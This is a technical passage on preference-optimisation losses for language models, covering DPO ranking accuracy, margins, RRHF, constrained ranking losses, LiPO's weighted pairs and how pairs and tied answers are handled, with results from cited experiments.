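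They tested four chat models from 2023 and early 2024 on pairs with labels from several people. They also calculated the accuracy that perfect training would achieve, which depends on β, so the table gives the median over a range of values:

| Model | Total probability | With perfect training | Average per token | With perfect training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr 7B DPO | 42% | 99% | 54% | 98% |
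| Tulu 2 7B DPO | 42% | 99% | 53% | 97% |
| Gemma 7B IT | 40% | 93% | 54% | 73% |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 40% | 99% | 53% | 97% |

Length probably explains much of the difference between the two measures. Chen and colleagues note that people usually prefer the longer response, which tends to have the lower total probability. Even when probabilities are averaged per token, accuracy is barely better than guessing.

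The figures for perfect training come from a formula. If a fraction α of people prefer the first response, then after perfect optimisation

π(preferred)/π(rejected) = π_ref(preferred)/π_ref(rejected) · (α/(1−α))^(1/β).

With β = 0.1 and 60% of people in favour, the last factor is 1.5¹⁰, or about 58. Perfect training therefore corrects the order only if the reference model made the rejected response less than 58 times as probable as the preferred one. With 80% in favour, the limit is about a million.

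When lengths differ, even odds of a million to one can be too small to reverse the reference model's order. In the earlier example of two responses with 50 and 200 tokens, the reference model's log-probabilities differ by 150. To reverse their order at β = 0.1, the odds in favour of the longer response would have to be about 3.3 million to one. A wrong order by total probability is therefore sometimes the result that the objective specifies, rather than a failure of training.

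The same reasoning shows why a low loss can leave a wrong order in place. Let c be the amount by which the rejected response's log-probability exceeds the preferred one's under the reference model. The implicit-reward gap is

gap = β · (log π(preferred) − log π(rejected) + c).

The preferred response is at least as probable as the other exactly when the gap is at least βc, so Chen and colleagues conclude that the loss must fall to −log σ(βc) or below. The requirements for β = 0.1 are:

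| c | Required gap | Loss at that gap | Remaining push |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.31 | 0.27 |
| 30 | 3 | 0.049 | 0.047 |
| 50 | 5 | 0.007 | 0.007 |

The loss on a pair with c = 50 can fall from its initial 0.69 to 0.05 while the pair is still in the wrong order. By then the pair's push has fallen to about a tenth of its initial strength, so further progress is slow.

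Chen and colleagues trained GPT-2, Pythia 2.8B and Llama 2 7B with DPO on human comparisons of chat responses, and tracked whether each model ordered the training pairs correctly. In the Pythia 2.8B run, which they describe in detail, fewer than 10% of the initially misordered pairs were in the right order when the loss on new data was lowest. Training mostly widened the gap in pairs that were already in the right order. These results come from only one training dataset, but the threshold is a mathematical result and does not depend on the data.

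The threshold also applies to every pair in a longer list. The full order by probability is correct only if each of the K−1 neighbouring pairs reaches its own required gap, and the remaining pairs then reach theirs too. Adding more pairs to the loss does not lower any of the required gaps.

A policy trained without a reference model faces no such threshold, because the loss acts directly on the order of its average log-probabilities. This helps explain how Li and colleagues could train a policy to order more than 94% of pairs correctly. They also found that, on new lists, training on complete rankings largely preserved the order among the three lower-ranked responses, while training on pairs reversed it.

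Limited capacity can also prevent a policy from learning the order. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) gives an example with three responses whose true rewards are 1, 2 and 0. The policy has one parameter, θ, and gives them probabilities proportional to exp(θ), exp(−θ) and 1. With 50 comparisons between responses 1 and 3 and only five for each of the other pairs, DPO produced probabilities of 0.47, 0.21 and 0.32, making the best response the least likely. With ten comparisons per pair, the probabilities were 0.21, 0.48 and 0.31.

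A full ranking includes every pair once, so this kind of imbalance can't occur within a list. But even the balanced result ranks response 3 above response 1, although response 1 has the higher true reward. Response 3 always lies between the other two, so any θ that ranks response 1 above it also puts response 2 last. Language models have far more parameters, but related responses constrain one another in a similar way when they depend on the same parameters.

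Later papers have mostly measured the order of implicit rewards instead of repeating the tests of Chen and colleagues. *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) defines accuracy this way, and cites them for the point that a correct order of implicit rewards does not imply a correct order of probabilities. *AgenticGen* (2026), a system that generates video advertisements, reports an average accuracy of 50.2% before DPO and 57.4% after. The first figure uses probabilities and the second uses implicit rewards, so the increase does not show that DPO improved the order of probabilities.

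### Ranking accuracy and generated text

Ranking accuracy measures how a policy scores existing responses, each of which the policy is very unlikely to generate. For example, a 50-token response with an average log-probability of −1 per token has a probability of about 2 × 10⁻²². Reversing the ranking of two such responses therefore has no visible effect on generated text unless the probabilities of many similar responses also change.

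Chen and colleagues compared ranking accuracy with win rate, the share of comparisons in which a GPT-4 judge favoured the model's responses. They measured win rate on 500 responses while training Pythia 2.8B with DPO. Both measures rose at first. As the parameters moved further from their starting values, ranking accuracy kept rising but win rate fell, even though the loss on new data was still improving. In another experiment, the two measures agreed better when the reference model had a strong influence.

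Li and colleagues compared 17 Llama-2 runs with different losses and settings, and found that runs that ordered more pairs correctly on new data tended to have lower win rates against the original model. The rank correlations were −0.78 and −0.79, using win rates based on scores from two reward models. Win rates were higher in runs that left more probability on the original model's ten most likely tokens. Some of the runs had collapsed, and most settings had only one random seed, so the size of the correlation may not carry over to ordinary training.

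Text quality can also decline without a collapse. The same team trained a fine-tuned Llama-3-8B with SimPO, which scores responses by average log-probability and requires a minimum gap between their scores. After the basic amount of training, the two reward models scored its text higher than the starting model's on 63% to 65% of prompts. After three times as much training, this fell to 33% to 34%, although no single token dominated the output.

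## Enforcing the order with hinges, margins and constraints

A ranking requires that s_i > s_j whenever response i ranks above response j. A loss turns each requirement into a penalty. The designs below differ in how large a score gap they require, when they stop widening it, and what they add to preserve the policy's ability to generate text.

### Neighbouring pairs already fix the order

If A scores above B, B above C, and C above D, then the other three inequalities follow. K−1 inequalities between neighbours are enough to fix the order of K responses, so for eight responses, seven of the 28 pairs determine the rest.

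Adding a margin m does not change this. If every pair of neighbours is at least m apart, responses two places apart differ by at least 2m, responses three places apart by at least 3m, and so on. A hinge loss on neighbours with margin m is therefore zero for exactly the same scores as a hinge loss on all pairs, whether the margin for each pair is m or m times the distance in rank. A distant pair adds a constraint only if its margin is larger than the sum of the neighbouring margins between the two responses. For example, labellers who rate each pair separately might produce margins of 0.5 for A over B and for B over C, but 2 for A over C.

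The extra pairs do change the gradient. Under a hinge loss, a pair whose gap is below the margin pushes its higher-ranked response up with strength 1 and its lower-ranked response down with strength 1, and any other pair does nothing. On the earlier example, where A, B, C and D score 1.0, 1.2, 0.1 and −0.5, the summed losses and net pushes are:

| | No margin, all pairs | Margin 1, neighbours only | Margin 1, all pairs | Margins 1, 2, 3 by rank distance |
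|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss | 0.2 | 1.6 | 1.7 | 4.5 |
| Active pairs | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Push on A | +1 | +1 | +2 | +3 |
| Push on B | −1 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| Push on C | 0 | +1 | 0 | 0 |
| Push on D | 0 | −1 | −1 | −3 |

The methods in the last three columns have the same solutions, but their first steps towards them differ in direction. The difference is greatest when a response is far out of place. Suppose A is the best response but scores 0, while B, C and D score 3, 2 and 1. With no margin, A gets a push of +1 if the loss compares only neighbours, because one of its pairs is misordered, and +3 if the loss compares all pairs, because three are.

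### From constraints to penalties

The strictest way to use the inequalities is to allow no violations. In the web search setting of Joachims, this means finding the smallest feature weights w for which every preferred document scores at least 1 higher than the other document in its pair. If no weights satisfy every pair, for example because two clicks contradict each other, the problem has no solution.

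RankSVM avoids this by giving each pair a slack variable ξ ≥ 0, the amount by which the pair may fall short. It minimises

½‖w‖² + C · Σ ξ, subject to gap ≥ 1 − ξ for every pair.

For any given weights, the smallest slack allowed is max(0, 1 − gap), which is the hinge loss. The constrained problem is therefore the same as the penalised one, and C sets how heavily violations are penalised. When C is low, leaving a pair in the wrong order can give a lower objective value than correcting it. If some set of weights satisfies every pair's constraint, a high enough C makes the solution satisfy them all, because the problem is convex and every local minimum is global.

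That guarantee does not hold for language models. Their scores depend on the parameters in a complicated way, so gradient descent may stop far from the best solution. The loss also averages over many prompts that share parameters, and usually includes other terms, so a violation on one list can persist because correcting it would increase the total loss. Even a perfect fit to the training lists does not guarantee the correct order on new ones.

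The value of the loss limits how many pairs can be misordered. With margin m, each misordered pair adds at least m to the hinge loss, so the number of misordered pairs is at most the summed loss divided by m. In the example, a loss of 1.7 with margin 1 means that at most one pair is misordered. A misordered pair adds at least 0.69 to the logistic loss, so its total of 2.23 on the same scores allows up to three. Without a margin, the hinge loss gives no such limit, because a misordered pair can add almost nothing to it. It also does not require a strict order, since a model that gives every response the same score has a loss of zero.

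### Fixed margins and margins by rank

Zhao, Khalman and colleagues (2022), in *Calibrating Sequence Likelihood Improves Conditional Language Generation*, introduced SLiC as an extra training stage for models that write summaries and other short texts. The model generates several candidates for each input. A similarity measure based on the model's internal states then ranks them by closeness to a human-written reference. The loss takes one random pair of candidates at a time:

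max(0, m − log π(better) + log π(worse)).

Because each pair is equally likely to be sampled, the average gradient matches that of the all-pairs hinge loss with a fixed margin, but each step needs memory for only two candidates.

*BRIO* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2022) ranks candidate summaries by ROUGE, a measure of word overlap with the reference summary, and scores them by length-corrected log-probability. Its loss uses all pairs of candidates at once, with a margin of λ for neighbours in the ranking, 2λ for candidates two places apart, and so on.

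Zhao and colleagues compared these designs on four summarisation datasets, using a model of about 500 million parameters. Relative to the model before this stage, the average ROUGE score rose by 4.27% with the fixed margin, 3.63% with a margin proportional to the difference in similarity, and 3.49% with BRIO's loss. They conclude that the order of the candidates matters more than how far apart they are in quality. The evidence for this is modest, because the differences are small, the ranking of the three losses varied between datasets, and BRIO's loss differs from the fixed-margin loss in using whole lists as well as in its margins. But nothing in the comparison suggests that the more elaborate margins are worth the added complexity.

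In BRIO's results, such a loss brought candidates closer to the intended order but came nowhere near enforcing it. The summarisation model BART gave the better of two candidates the higher probability 54.8% of the time before training and 79.6% after. Over 16 candidates per article, however, the average rank correlation between probability and ROUGE rose only from 0.05 to 0.18 on each model's own summaries, and from 0.12 to 0.28 on summaries from another model.

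Even this partial order improved the summaries. Both teams generated text with beam search, which keeps several partial texts and returns the most probable one. When Liu and colleagues raised the number of partial texts from four to 100, BART's ROUGE-1 score, which counts matching single words, fell from 44.3 to 42.8 because the wider search found texts that were more probable but worse. BRIO's score rose from 47.8 to 48.2. Beam search compares whole texts by probability, so the order in which the model ranks them directly affects the output. The benefit is less direct when a model samples one token at a time.

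### Margins by rating

Labellers often record how much better one response is, and that rating can set the margin. Meta trained the reward model for Llama 2 (2023) with the penalty log(1 + exp(m − gap)), using a larger margin m for pairs that labellers rated as further apart. Meta removed the margin for Llama 3 because it made less difference as the data grew. *Direct Preference Optimization with an Offset* (Amini, Vieira and Cotterell, 2024) adds the same kind of margin to DPO.

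Adding a margin to a logistic loss shifts the curve but does not create a point at which training stops. With m = 1 and a gap of 1, the push is still 0.5, compared with 0.27 without the margin, whereas a hinge with the same margin would have stopped at that gap. The rating therefore controls how hard the loss pushes a pair but does not set the final gap.

Ratings can also scale the scores. Preference Ranking Optimization (PRO), as formulated in *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization*, uses the list likelihood but multiplies each lower-ranked response's average log-probability by the difference between its reward and that of the response above it. When two responses are nearly equal in quality, the multiplier is close to zero, so the worse one receives almost no downward push.

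### RRHF

RRHF brought the BRIO approach to chat models and simplified it. It drops the margins, which Yuan and colleagues found unnecessary and slow to tune. What remains is

Σ max(0, s_j − s_i) over all pairs with i ranked above j, minus log π(best response),

where s is the average log-probability per token. The second part is an imitation term. It trains the policy to reproduce the response with the highest reward, as in ordinary supervised fine-tuning, and both parts have equal weight.

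In the main experiments, each prompt came with four responses sampled from the starting model and two from a dataset of human preferences about helpfulness and harmlessness. A reward model ranked all six. Yuan and colleagues compared RRHF with PPO, the reinforcement learning algorithm that developers then commonly used with reward models. The table gives the average reward for models that started from the 7-billion-parameter Alpaca:

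| Model | Average reward |
|---|---|
| Alpaca before training | −1.18 |
| Imitation term only | −1.14 |
| PPO | −1.03 |
| RRHF, candidates from beam search | −1.03 |
| RRHF, candidates from random sampling | −0.96 |
| Alpaca, best of four samples | −0.97 |

The second and fourth rows used the same candidates, so the ranking term accounts for most of the gain there. The same reward model ranked the training responses and scored the results, which favours any method that fits that model closely. In a small human evaluation of 100 comparisons, RRHF won 27 against PPO, lost 25 and tied 48.

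The trained policy's average reward was usually close to that of the best candidate for each prompt. With candidates generated by beam search, for example, the policy averaged −1.03 and the best candidates −1.00. Yuan and colleagues conclude that the method learns to produce in one attempt what would otherwise require sampling several responses and keeping the best. The quality of the candidates therefore limits the result. Starting from LLaMA, whose own samples were much worse, RRHF reached only −1.27 with beam-search candidates.

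The weight of the ranking term strongly affects results, and BRIO and RRHF needed different values. In BRIO, which also adds an imitation term, ROUGE-1 rose from 44.3 without the ranking term to 46.0 at a weight of 1, 47.2 at 10 and 47.8 at 100, then fell to 46.8 at 1,000. Because of these results, Yuan and colleagues tried weights of 10 and 100 for RRHF. They report, without giving figures, that both did worse than 1 in preliminary experiments. The weights are not directly comparable between the two methods, since a weight's effect also depends on the margins, the number of candidates and their lengths.

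### When a better order makes a worse model

The strongest evidence against unrestricted ranking losses comes from maths word problems. In *Making Large Language Models Better Reasoners with Alignment*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) generated eight solutions to each of 1,000 primary-school problems and ranked them by the average of three ChatGPT grades, each from 1 to 10. They then trained LLaMA models to imitate reference solutions, with or without an added ranking loss. All the ranking losses scored solutions by average log-probability.

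The table below gives the results for the 7-billion-parameter model. The third column is the share of pairs in which a correct solution scored higher than an incorrect one, measured on fresh solutions to the training problems. Perplexity measures how improbable the correct solutions are per token, with 1 meaning certainty.

| Added to imitation | New problems solved | Pairs ordered correctly | Perplexity of correct solutions |
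|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 20.8% | 68.7% | 1.60 |
| RRHF's ranking term | 7.5% | 87.4% | 1.80 |
| PRO | 18.7% | 86.6% | 2.34 |
| Wang and colleagues' loss, unconstrained | 7.0% | 88.9% | 7.81 |

Every ranking loss improved the order but reduced the number of problems solved. In one example, the unconstrained model repeated a meaningless fragment of arithmetic until its answer ended. The imitation term was present throughout but did not prevent the damage.

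Wang and colleagues attribute RRHF's failure to the shape of the hinge. Whenever a lower-ranked response scores higher than a better one, the loss pushes the lower-ranked response down at full strength, whether the gap in scores is 0.001 or 10. The lower-ranked solutions came from the same fine-tuned model and were mostly reasonable text, so pushing them down hard also damages the model's ability to write good solutions.

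To test this, they multiplied the gradient of RRHF's ranking term by a constant. Accuracy rose from 7.5% at full strength to 11.8% at 0.5 and 18.8% at 0.1, still below the 20.8% reached without the ranking term. The term's strength therefore explains only part of the problem. Comparing the hinge with the logistic loss also suggests this. For a very small violation, the logistic loss's gradient has a magnitude of 0.5, half that of the hinge, and it continues to act after the order is correct.

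### The constrained losses

The remedy that Wang and colleagues propose is to restrict the downward push itself. Their basic loss puts all pairs into one logarithm:

L = log(1 + Σ exp(s_j − s_i)), summed over all pairs with i ranked above j.

For a single pair, this is the logistic loss. For a list, the pairs' gradient weights sum to less than 1, and the worst violations have the largest weights. With the example scores, the misordered pair A and B has a weight of 0.31, and the other five pairs have weights between 0.05 and 0.14.

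The first restriction, the detached constraint, treats s_j as a fixed number when computing the gradient. The loss still compares the two scores, but it can only close a wrong gap by raising the better response. In the example, the net pushes change as follows:

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic loss | +0.47 | −0.18 | −0.05 | −0.24 |
| Detached constraint | +0.47 | +0.13 | +0.14 | 0 |

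No negative pushes remain, so this is ordinary imitation of the better responses, with more weight on those that the model currently undervalues.

The second restriction, the boundary constraint, allows a lower-ranked response to fall, but only to a certain point. For each response j, take the lowest score among all responses ranked above it and subtract a small distance d. Call the result b_j. The loss becomes

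L = log(1 + Σ [exp(s_j − s_i) + exp(2b_j − s_i − s_j)]).

The first exponential pushes s_j down and the second pushes it up. They balance when s_j − s_i = 2b_j − s_i − s_j, which simplifies to s_j = b_j. With d = 0.15 in the example, B's boundary is 0.85 and its score is 1.2, so the loss pushes B down in its pair with A. D's boundary is −0.05 and its score is −0.5, so the loss pushes D up in all its pairs, although D is already in the right place and a hinge with margin 0.15 would not move it.

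Both restrictions reversed the damage. The figures are again for the 7-billion-parameter model:

| Added to imitation | New problems solved |
|---|---|
| Basic loss | 7.0% |
| Basic loss, only the lowest-ranked responses detached | 12.6% |
| Basic loss, all lower scores detached | 25.7% |
| Basic loss with boundary constraint | 26.1% |
| RRHF's ranking term, lower scores detached | 25.5% |
| PRO, lower scores detached | 25.8% |

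In the second row, Wang and colleagues protected only the lowest-ranked responses. They expected this to be enough because, under the chain of inequalities, each response above them should score higher. The result was far worse than with no ranking loss. When only a penalty enforces the inequalities, the scores of the higher-ranked responses can still fall.

The last row also helps explain why PRO did less harm than RRHF in the original comparison. PRO solved 18.7% of problems with its reward-based multipliers and 7.2% without them. Once the lower scores were detached, removing the multipliers made almost no difference (25.8% with them, 25.4% without). This suggests that the multipliers had helped mainly by weakening the downward push on solutions that were nearly as good.

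These experiments establish that the downward push caused the damage, since detaching it changed nothing else in the loss. They give much weaker evidence that ranking itself helps. A baseline that added the correct sampled solutions to the imitation data solved 25.1% of problems. Averaged over four LLaMA models, this baseline reached 29.0% and the boundary constraint reached 29.9%. With only correct and incorrect labels, on three datasets, the better of the two constrained losses beat the baseline by 0.1 to 0.6 percentage points on average. Most of the improvement over ordinary fine-tuning therefore came from making good solutions more likely, and little came from ordering the rest.

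RRHF's ranking term helped with chat but hurt with mathematics. Wang and colleagues suggest that the best weight varies by task. Another likely factor is that a flawed solution shares most of its steps and wording with a correct one, so lowering the flawed solution's likelihood tends to lower the correct one's too, as in the earlier experiments on likelihood displacement. All of these models date from 2023 or before, and none of the experiments shows whether the harm is as large in larger models.

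### What each safeguard costs

An imitation term is the safeguard that requires the least extra computation, because the forward pass on the best response has already computed the probabilities it needs. It protects that response directly and others only through shared parameters. Its importance seems to depend on the rest of the loss. SLiC kept about 85% of its gain when Zhao and colleagues removed the term, but Liu and colleagues report that BRIO without it can no longer generate summaries and is useful only for choosing among existing ones. The difference may be because BRIO's length correction allows larger changes in a summary's total log-probability before the margin is met. The SLiC variant for human feedback kept the term, imitating either a supervised response or the top-ranked candidate. In both cases, the policy learns to copy one response when several might have been equally good.

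A reference model limits how far the policy moves, but requires more memory or an extra pass over each response. RRHF worked without one when its candidates were fixed in advance. When Yuan and colleagues drew new candidates from the changing policy, the average reward rose to 0.34, but the text became friendly and meaningless, with replies that mostly thanked the user. Subtracting a small Kullback–Leibler penalty from the reward restored normal text and lowered the average to −0.86, still better than the original method. DPO also has a reference model, but uses it only to compute the gap between the two responses in a pair, which does not stop both from losing probability.

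Detaching the lower scores adds no computation and has no settings to tune. However, the loss can no longer directly lower a bad response's score, which is a serious limitation when the goal is to make harmful answers rarer. The boundary constraint keeps that ability but requires a choice of d. As Wang and colleagues increased d, performance rose and then fell, and the best values differed between models and datasets. The boundary is also relative to the scores, so if every score in a list falls by the same amount, the boundary falls with them and the loss stays the same. Their derivation holds 2b_j − s_i fixed when computing the gradient, which makes the total push on the scores upward and so works against a common fall.

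In *Some things are more CRINGE than others*, Xu, Lee and colleagues (2023) sample an alternative to each token of the rejected response from the model's own most likely tokens, and train the model to prefer it. This is meant to keep the probability lost by rejected tokens from moving to rare or poor ones. An imitation term raises the probability of the preferred response. A multiplier, σ((b − gap)/τ), reduces the whole loss as the gap in log-probability between the preferred and rejected responses grows past b, with τ setting how gradually this happens.

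Xu and colleagues also tested a multiplier that switches abruptly from one to zero, like the gradient of a hinge. On a benchmark of general instructions, a 7-billion-parameter Llama model won 52.0% of comparisons against an older OpenAI model with the gradual multiplier, 47.8% with the abrupt one, 45.9% with no multiplier and 50.2% with DPO. This does not show that smoothness alone is better, because the gradual multiplier also has its own gradient, which widens the gap, while the abrupt one has none. The method also adds four settings to tune: b, τ, the weight of the penalty on rejected tokens, and the number of likely tokens to sample from. They tested it only on pairs. In a ranked list, a middle response would be preferred in some pairs and rejected in others, so the same tokens would be both imitated and penalised.

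## Which pairs to include and how to weight them

A ranked list of eight responses contains 28 pairs, but a loss can use fewer of them or give them unequal weights. The main options are:

- best against worst, which uses one pair
- best against the rest, which uses seven
- all 28 pairs with equal weight
- all 28 pairs, weighted by the responses' ranks and their difference in quality
- the list likelihood, which has no separate pairs because it scores the whole ranking at once.

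The choice of pairs and weights affects the statistical bias of the learned scores, how easily the model overfits, and the direction of training from the first step. At the start of DPO, all implicit rewards are zero, so the push on a response depends only on its rank. The table gives these pushes, scaled so that the upward ones sum to 1. It leaves out weighted pairs, whose pushes also depend on quality labels.

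| Rank | Best against worst | Best against the rest | All pairs | List likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +1.00 | +1.00 | +0.44 | +0.33 |
| 2 | 0 | −0.14 | +0.31 | +0.28 |
| 3 | 0 | −0.14 | +0.19 | +0.21 |
| 4 | 0 | −0.14 | +0.06 | +0.14 |
| 5 | 0 | −0.14 | −0.06 | +0.04 |
| 6 | 0 | −0.14 | −0.19 | −0.08 |
| 7 | 0 | −0.14 | −0.31 | −0.27 |
| 8 | −1.00 | −0.14 | −0.44 | −0.65 |

When eight responses have equal scores, comparing the best with each of the others pushes the second-best down as hard as the worst. The all-pairs loss treats the top and bottom of the list symmetrically. The list likelihood puts almost two thirds of its downward push on the last response. Before scaling, its push on the response at rank r is 1 − (1/8 + 1/7 + … + 1/(9 − r)), with one fraction for each draw that includes the response. The last response is in every draw, including the late ones, which have few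 competitors and therefore the largest fractions.

### Weighting pairs by rank and quality

In web search, the order of the first few results matters much more than the order of the last few. LambdaLoss, a method from that field, therefore gives each pair a weight. Liu and colleagues apply it to language models in *LiPO*, with the implicit reward as the score:

L = Σ Δ_ij · log(1 + exp(−(s_i − s_j))), summed over all pairs with ψ_i > ψ_j,

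Δ_ij = |G_i − G_j| · |1/D(τ_i) − 1/D(τ_j)|,

with G_i = 2^ψ_i − 1 and D(τ) = log(1 + τ).

Here ψ is a response's quality label, between 0 and 1, and τ is its position in the list when sorted by the model's current scores. The weight comes from discounted cumulative gain (DCG), a standard measure of search quality equal to the sum of G_i/D(τ_i) over the list. Swapping two responses in the model's ranking changes DCG by exactly Δ_ij, so the pairs whose order affects DCG most get the most weight.

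With base-2 logarithms, 1/D is 1 at the first position, 0.63 at the second, 0.33 at the seventh and 0.32 at the eighth. The same difference in quality therefore counts about 20 times as much between the first two positions as between the last two. The weight also depends on the labels. Liu and colleagues compare two lists of three responses, one labelled 0.99, 0.50 and 0.01, the other 0.51, 0.50 and 0.49. Equal-weight pairs and the list likelihood treat these lists identically, although the second contains almost no difference in quality. If the model ranks both lists the same way, LambdaLoss gives the pair of top and bottom responses about a fiftieth of the weight in the second list that it gives them in the first.

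In the earlier example of four responses, A, B, C and D score 1.0, 1.2, 0.1 and −0.5, so the model ranks B first and A second. Suppose their quality labels are 0.8, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.2. The weights are then:

| Pair | Difference in G | Difference in 1/D | Weight | Share of total weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A above B | 0.12 | 0.37 | 0.043 | 6% |
| A above C | 0.51 | 0.13 | 0.067 | 10% |
| A above D | 0.59 | 0.20 | 0.119 | 17% |
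| B above C | 0.39 | 0.50 | 0.197 | 28% |
| B above D | 0.48 | 0.57 | 0.271 | 39% |
| C above D | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.006 | 1% |

A and B are in the wrong order, but their pair gets only 6% of the weight because they are so close in quality. The net pushes are +0.065 on A, +0.067 on B, and −0.066 on both C and D. The weighted loss therefore raises both A and B and for now leaves their order wrong, whereas the loss with equal weights pushed B down to correct it. This makes sense if A and B really are almost equally good, but it is wrong if the aim is to learn the full order.

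The weights change during training because they depend on the model's own ranking. At a policy's first update, every implicit reward is zero, so all responses tie and the weights depend partly on how the code breaks ties.

### Results from LiPO

Liu and colleagues trained 770-million-parameter T5 models to summarise Reddit posts and to give helpful replies in a dialogue. The pairwise losses used every untied pair in each list of eight. Two automated judges then compared the trained model's output with the text used for supervised fine-tuning. One was the 11-billion-parameter model that had labelled the training responses, and the other was Google's PaLM 2. The table shows how often each judge preferred the trained model's output, in percent:

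| Loss | Summaries, labelling model | Summaries, PaLM 2 | Dialogue, labelling model | Dialogue, PaLM 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs, hinge | 87.2 | 67.2 | 89.7 | 42.1 |
| All pairs, logistic | 88.5 | 67.1 | 91.1 | 44.8 |
| List likelihood | 88.3 | 67.1 | 90.6 | 43.3 |
| Weighted pairs | 90.6 | 68.3 | 92.6 | 47.9 |

Weighted pairs came first in every column. The 95% margins are about 0.7 points for the labelling model and 1.1 for PaLM 2, so the lead on summaries is clear when the labelling model is the judge but not when PaLM 2 is. The labelling model is also a favourable judge for this method. It supplied the quality labels that only the weighted loss uses, and Liu and colleagues used its judgements to choose a checkpoint from each run.

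Human raters give more independent evidence. They saw the outputs of the three logistic and likelihood-based methods side by side and picked the best, or none:

| Task and policy size | All pairs | List likelihood | Weighted pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, 770 million | 19% | 16% | 40% |
| Dialogue, 770 million | 20% | 20% | 27% |
| Summaries, 11 billion | 25% | 19% | 27% |

On summaries, weighted pairs outperformed equal-weight pairs by 21 percentage points with the small policy but by only two with the large one. Part of the benefit of weighting may therefore be specific to weak models, although two sizes are too few to establish a trend.

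The weights use information that the other losses ignore, so Liu and colleagues also tried holding the quality factor or the rank factor constant. The full weight worked best on both tasks. Another test used only human rankings of three responses, without graded labels. PaLM 2 preferred the output after training with weighted pairs in 27.1% of cases, with equal-weight pairs in 25.5% and with the list likelihood in 23.5%. But there were only 155 test prompts, so the first two results differ by two or three prompts.

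Weighting mattered much less than whether the loss compared responses at all. Two losses that fitted each score to its own label, without comparing responses, reached only 49.4% and 64.1% on summaries with the labelling model as judge.

Most of the losses performed better with lists of more than two responses, but only weighted pairs gave reliable gains as the lists grew longer. The experiment does not separate the value of extra pairs from that of extra responses, because a list of eight has 28 times as many pairs as a list of two but also gives the model four times as much text per prompt.

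### From one pair to 28

*Ordinal Preference Optimization*, later retitled *Permutative Preference Alignment*, tests the selection of pairs more directly. Zhao and colleagues collected nine responses per prompt, four from an existing dataset and five from a fine-tuned Llama 3 model, and scored them with the reward model ArmoRM. They kept the top two, the bottom two and four of the other five, then trained policies with different losses on these lists of eight.

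The table gives each policy's win rate against its starting model, averaged over four evaluations. Two use reward models, ArmoRM and one other, to compare responses to held-out prompts. The other two use GPT-4 Turbo to compare responses on the chat benchmarks AlpacaEval and MT-Bench.

| Loss | Qwen2, 0.5 billion | Mistral, 7 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Best against worst | 57.1 | 67.4 |
| Best against the rest | 58.1 | 79.2 |
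| All pairs, logistic | 58.7 | 78.3 |
| All pairs, hinge | 59.7 | 79.3 |
| Weighted pairs | 58.8 | 80.7 |
| List likelihood | 58.2 | 79.4 |

Using only the best and worst responses lowered Mistral's performance by at least 11 points and the smaller model's by one to three points.

The Mistral figures depend heavily on β. The table uses β = 0.01 for best against worst and 0.05 for the other losses, because these values gave the best results. With β held equal, the second reward model's win rates for Mistral were:

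| β | Best against worst | All pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 61.3 | 79.2 |
| 0.05 | 66.4 | 85.3 |
| 0.01 | 71.9 | 72.7 |

The difference is about 18 points at the two higher values of β and less than one at the lowest. Results for best against worst kept improving as β fell to 0.01, the lowest value tried, so an even lower value might have worked better. This is probably because the best and worst responses are easy to tell apart, so their gap widens quickly and the push fades, while a smaller β keeps the gap small and the push strong for longer.

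On the same hardware, one pass over the data took 3 hours 28 minutes with two responses per prompt and 12 hours 38 minutes with all pairs from eight responses. The same training time could therefore cover three to four times as many prompts with a single pair from each, but the experiment did not test this.

In tests with Qwen2, the choice of penalty mattered about as much as the number of pairs. With β = 0.1 and only the best and worst responses, the win rate under the second reward model was 60.8% for the logistic loss and 63.4% for the hinge loss. Adding the other 27 pairs raised the logistic loss's win rate to 63.8% but did not improve the hinge loss's, which was 62.7%. Lists of four responses gave most of the logistic loss's improvement, with a win rate of 63.3%.

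The seven pairs that contain the best response worked about as well as all 28. Zhao and colleagues conclude that a variety of worse responses matters more than a variety of better ones. Their results leave room for doubt because the evaluations disagree. For Mistral, training on all pairs scored 0.9 points higher with each reward model, but training on the seven pairs scored 3.9 points higher on AlpacaEval and 1.9 higher on MT-Bench, which has only 80 questions. Length may explain some of the disagreement, since automated judges often give longer answers higher scores. On AlpacaEval, Mistral's responses were 32% longer than the starting model's after training on the seven pairs, 27% longer after training on all pairs, and 38% longer after training on weighted pairs.

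Zhao and colleagues propose training on a smooth approximation of DCG, divided by its highest possible value for the list, instead of on pairs. This method averaged 80.9 for Mistral, almost the same as the 80.7 for weighted pairs. Closer approximations of the metric tended to give worse models. Zhao and colleagues suggest this is because the exact metric stays constant until two responses swap places, so it often gives no gradient, and because it forces an order on responses that are almost equally good.

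### Tied answers

The all-pairs loss skips tied pairs, but the standard list likelihood needs a complete ranking, so code that uses it must put tied responses in an arbitrary order.

That invented order affects training. With eight answers, three of them correct, and all scores equal, the list likelihood pushes the correct answers by +0.88, +0.73 and +0.57, and the incorrect ones by +0.37, +0.12, −0.22, −0.72 and −1.72. Two incorrect answers get an upward push because they happened to come fourth and fifth. Over many random orders, the average push is a sensible +0.72 on a correct answer and −0.43 on an incorrect one, but each update contains arbitrary differences.

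Ordering tied answers at random pulls their scores together, as counting each tied pair in both directions does. If the code chooses the order once and reuses it on every pass, the model can learn that order as though it were a real preference.

GraphDPO avoids this by comparing each response only with strictly worse ones. A different team, Liu and colleagues, introduced it in *Beyond Pairs*. For each response i that has at least one worse response, the loss is

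ℓ_i = log(1 + Σ exp(s_j − s_i)), summed over all responses j in strictly worse groups.

The loss for the prompt is the average of these terms. With two responses it is the DPO loss, and for a complete ranking without ties it is the list likelihood divided by K − 1.

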